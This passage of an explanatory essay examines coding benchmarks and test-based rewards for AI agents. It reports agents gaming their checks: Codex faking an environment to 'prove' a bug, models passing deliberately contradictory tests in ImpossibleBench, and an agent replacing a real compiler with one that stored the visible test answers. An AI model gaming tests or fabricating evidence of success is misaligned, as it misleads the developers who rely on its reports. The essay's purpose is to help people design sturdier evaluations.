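GSO, a similar benchmark with 102 tasks, gives a point only for each correct patch that is at least as fast as the expert's. Opus 4.6 came first with 41%. GPT-5 came seventh of the eight models with 7%, although it was second on SWE-fficiency. The rankings differ partly because the benchmarks have different tasks. When Chen and colleagues scored both by GSO's rule, the rankings still disagreed on 6 of the 28 pairs of models, down from 9.

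A speed benchmark also needs tasks with a clear speedup to aim for. Chen and colleagues ran the experts' patches on four kinds of machine. In SWE-Perf, a third benchmark, the median patch reduced running time by only 0.03%, which is too little to distinguish from timing noise, so training an agent to match such small gains would mostly reward luck. Only 11 of SWE-Perf's 140 tasks met the benchmark's own rules in every run, compared with 411 of 498 for SWE-fficiency.

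### Passing tests as a reward or a stopping rule

Companies train coding models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the behaviour in its high-scoring attempts more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that developers usually build such tasks from past fixes in public projects, as in SWE-bench, and reward a solution for passing the hidden tests. This works on a very large scale because no person has to judge the solution.

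Agents also use tests as a stopping rule. An agent revises its code until the tests pass, then reports that the task is done.

When AI code is optimised against tests, a wrong program that passes counts the same as a correct one. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing, and an 85% chance of failing. An agent with one attempt has a 5% chance of producing a wrong program that passes. If it keeps trying until the tests pass, and the attempts are independent, that chance rises to 5 / (10 + 5), or 33%. In training, a third of the rewarded attempts would be wrong.

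If only 1% of attempts at a harder task were correct, and 5% were still wrong but passed the tests, then 5 out of 6 rewarded attempts (83%) would be wrong. So a weak test suite does the most damage on difficult tasks, where correct solutions are too rare to outnumber the wrong ones that pass.

Gui's experiment fits this pattern. On hard problems, nearly every recent model tested tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, but models rarely did so on easy ones. Gui thinks the models learned this from training tasks that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but Gui observed only the finished models, not their training.

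Tests that reject correct programs also distort training. With the shop's bad test at 50, a model would earn a reward only if it charged 5 dollars, which breaks the shop's rule.

A stopping rule that only looks for test failures can also be met when no tests run. Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes an automatic check that had to approve each new version of some monitoring software in an ordinary release process. Neither of its two tests for false alarms ran, and only six of its eight consistency tests did. The check found no failures among the tests that had run, and approved the software for about two weeks. Jeon fixed the check by making it fail whenever fewer tests ran than should have. The original rule violates Weyuker's axiom that an empty test suite is never adequate, because it would accept one.

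An agent that produces its own evidence can also satisfy a request without doing what the person wanted. In 2025, Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that introduced a bug and prove it was the right one. Codex made a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had set up an artificial environment to fake the result.

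### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests by violating the task in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed tests from two coding benchmarks to contradict the task description. In the shop, the description might say that an order of 50 ships free while a test asserts a charge of 5. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests. Since a correct program would always fail, the pass rate should have been zero.

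When the researchers changed one expected result in each SWE-bench task, GPT-5 passed 76%. On short, single-function problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9%. This may be because descriptions of tasks in large projects often leave cases open, so a model might reasonably take the changed test for an extra requirement. In a second version, the researchers kept the original assertion and added one that contradicted it, so no solution could satisfy both without cheating. GPT-5 still passed 54% of those SWE-bench tasks.

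The table shows how the pass rate on tasks with contradictory assertions changed with the working conditions.

| Change in conditions | Models and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions, with feedback | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

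Hiding the tests reduced the rate almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original, fair tasks. The option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to OpenAI's models.

These rates come from 2025 models and may not apply to current ones. They also come from tasks that nobody could solve honestly. Such tasks should be uncommon in practice, but developers create them by accident when a test contradicts the task description.

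### High scores that hide unfinished work

Agents more often pass tests with incomplete programs than by violating the task outright. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 larger projects, from a parser for a common data format to an operating system. The agents could run a visible set of tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A hidden set combined the features in ways the written specification required. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each command separately, and the commands didn't work together.

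Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so those scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger for larger projects. Among the runs with the biggest gaps, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the code, although length predicted the gap only roughly.

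The most extreme case involved a C compiler. One agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a substitute that only stored the answers to the visible tests. The substitute passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

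Deliberate substitutes like this were rare, so the gap is a better measure of missing work than of dishonesty. Improving the visible tests helped in some projects. Adding tests of combined features narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 in the database project but widened it by 25 points in the C compiler.

### A compiler tested against another compiler

Tests can guide agents through a very large project when the oracle is strong enough. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks in early 2026, at a cost of just under $20,000. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the verifier must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build Linux.

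The agents got stuck on Linux at first. When the compiled system failed, they couldn't tell which of its many files the compiler had translated wrongly, so all 16 agents worked on the same fault. Carlini solved this by using GCC, the established compiler, as an oracle. His test program compiled a random selection of most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If Linux worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could move more of those files to GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then work on a different fault.

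Zhao and colleagues later ran this compiler on SpecBench, which the agents had not used. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The agents had relied on a large GCC test suite that checks only valid programs. GCC itself rejects invalid programs, so the agents had a good oracle, but they lacked invalid programs to test with.

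The 83.3% figure probably makes the compiler look better than it is, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that same GCC suite. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games use an even stricter check. In *matching decompilation*, the reconstructed C code must compile to the same machine code (processor instructions) as the original game, byte for byte. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* reports that an AI system matched 74% of the functions in a benchmark, and then 51% of a Game Boy Advance game from 2001.

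If a reconstruction compiles to the same machine code as the original, it gives the same output for every input and runs at the same speed on the same machine. It also keeps any faults in the original. A reconstruction that behaves correctly but compiles to different bytes fails this check, and the check doesn't measure whether the source code is readable.

### Right answers at a fraction of the speed

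Claude's C compiler passed its tests but produced slow programs. Carlini assigned one agent to make those programs efficient, but he reports that with all optimisations enabled they were still less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations disabled.

Gnanasekaran found a somewhat smaller difference in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*. He used both compilers on a program that simulates a simple theoretical computer, and the two versions produced identical output in all test cases. Claude's version took 2.76 times as long as GCC's at the O2 optimisation level. It was 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised version, so Carlini's comparison does not hold for every program.

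Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is written as a joke but contains real measurements of eight programs from SPEC CPU2017. Using Claude's compiler instead of GCC reduced performance by more than 70% on average, so a typical program took over three times as long. Some programs executed more than ten times as many instructions. The speed benchmark also revealed that one of the eight programs crashed every time on an Arm processor.

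The agents couldn't detect this slowness from pass-or-fail tests, because a slow program with the right output passes. The ReLU kernel had the opposite problem. It ran very fast but gave wrong answers for negative numbers. Luu writes that when agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything that isn't prevented from getting worse will quickly get worse. A developer who cares about both speed and correctness therefore has to check both throughout the project.

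A time limit in the tests would have shown Carlini's agents that their programs were too slow. The agents might still have failed to fix them, since Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations and only partly succeeded.

### What makes a target safe

Speed is safest as a target when the program already exists and only needs to run faster. As with ripgrep, the old version can serve as the oracle, and the tester can draw new inputs for every attempt, so a program that only stored the old answers would fail. KernelBench used PyTorch as its oracle and still accepted the incorrect ReLU kernel, so the inputs also have to cover everything that happens in real use. In the shop, comparing the two versions on last year's orders would reveal the missing address check only if some of those orders had invalid addresses.

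It also helps to measure speed as users experience it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts each kernel into the software that runs a complete AI model, then measures how long a user waits for the output and how accurate it is. The timing and accuracy checks run in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. A kernel that postpones work makes the user wait longer, and one that skips work that matters makes the output less accurate. An average accuracy score could still miss a rare mistake, just as a sample of the shop's orders might not include one for exactly 50 dollars.

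Tests are safest as a target when the specification is precise and the agent can't see or change the tests that decide whether it has succeeded. Hidden tests are less protective if the agent gets feedback from them. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a model learns which hidden inputs it failed on, it could adjust its code to those inputs without correcting the underlying fault. The final version therefore needs tests that have given the agent no feedback. The agent also needs permission to report that a task is impossible or a test is wrong. Having this permission made a large difference for GPT-5 and o3.

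A new feature with a vague description has few of these protections. No earlier version can supply the right answers, and the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.
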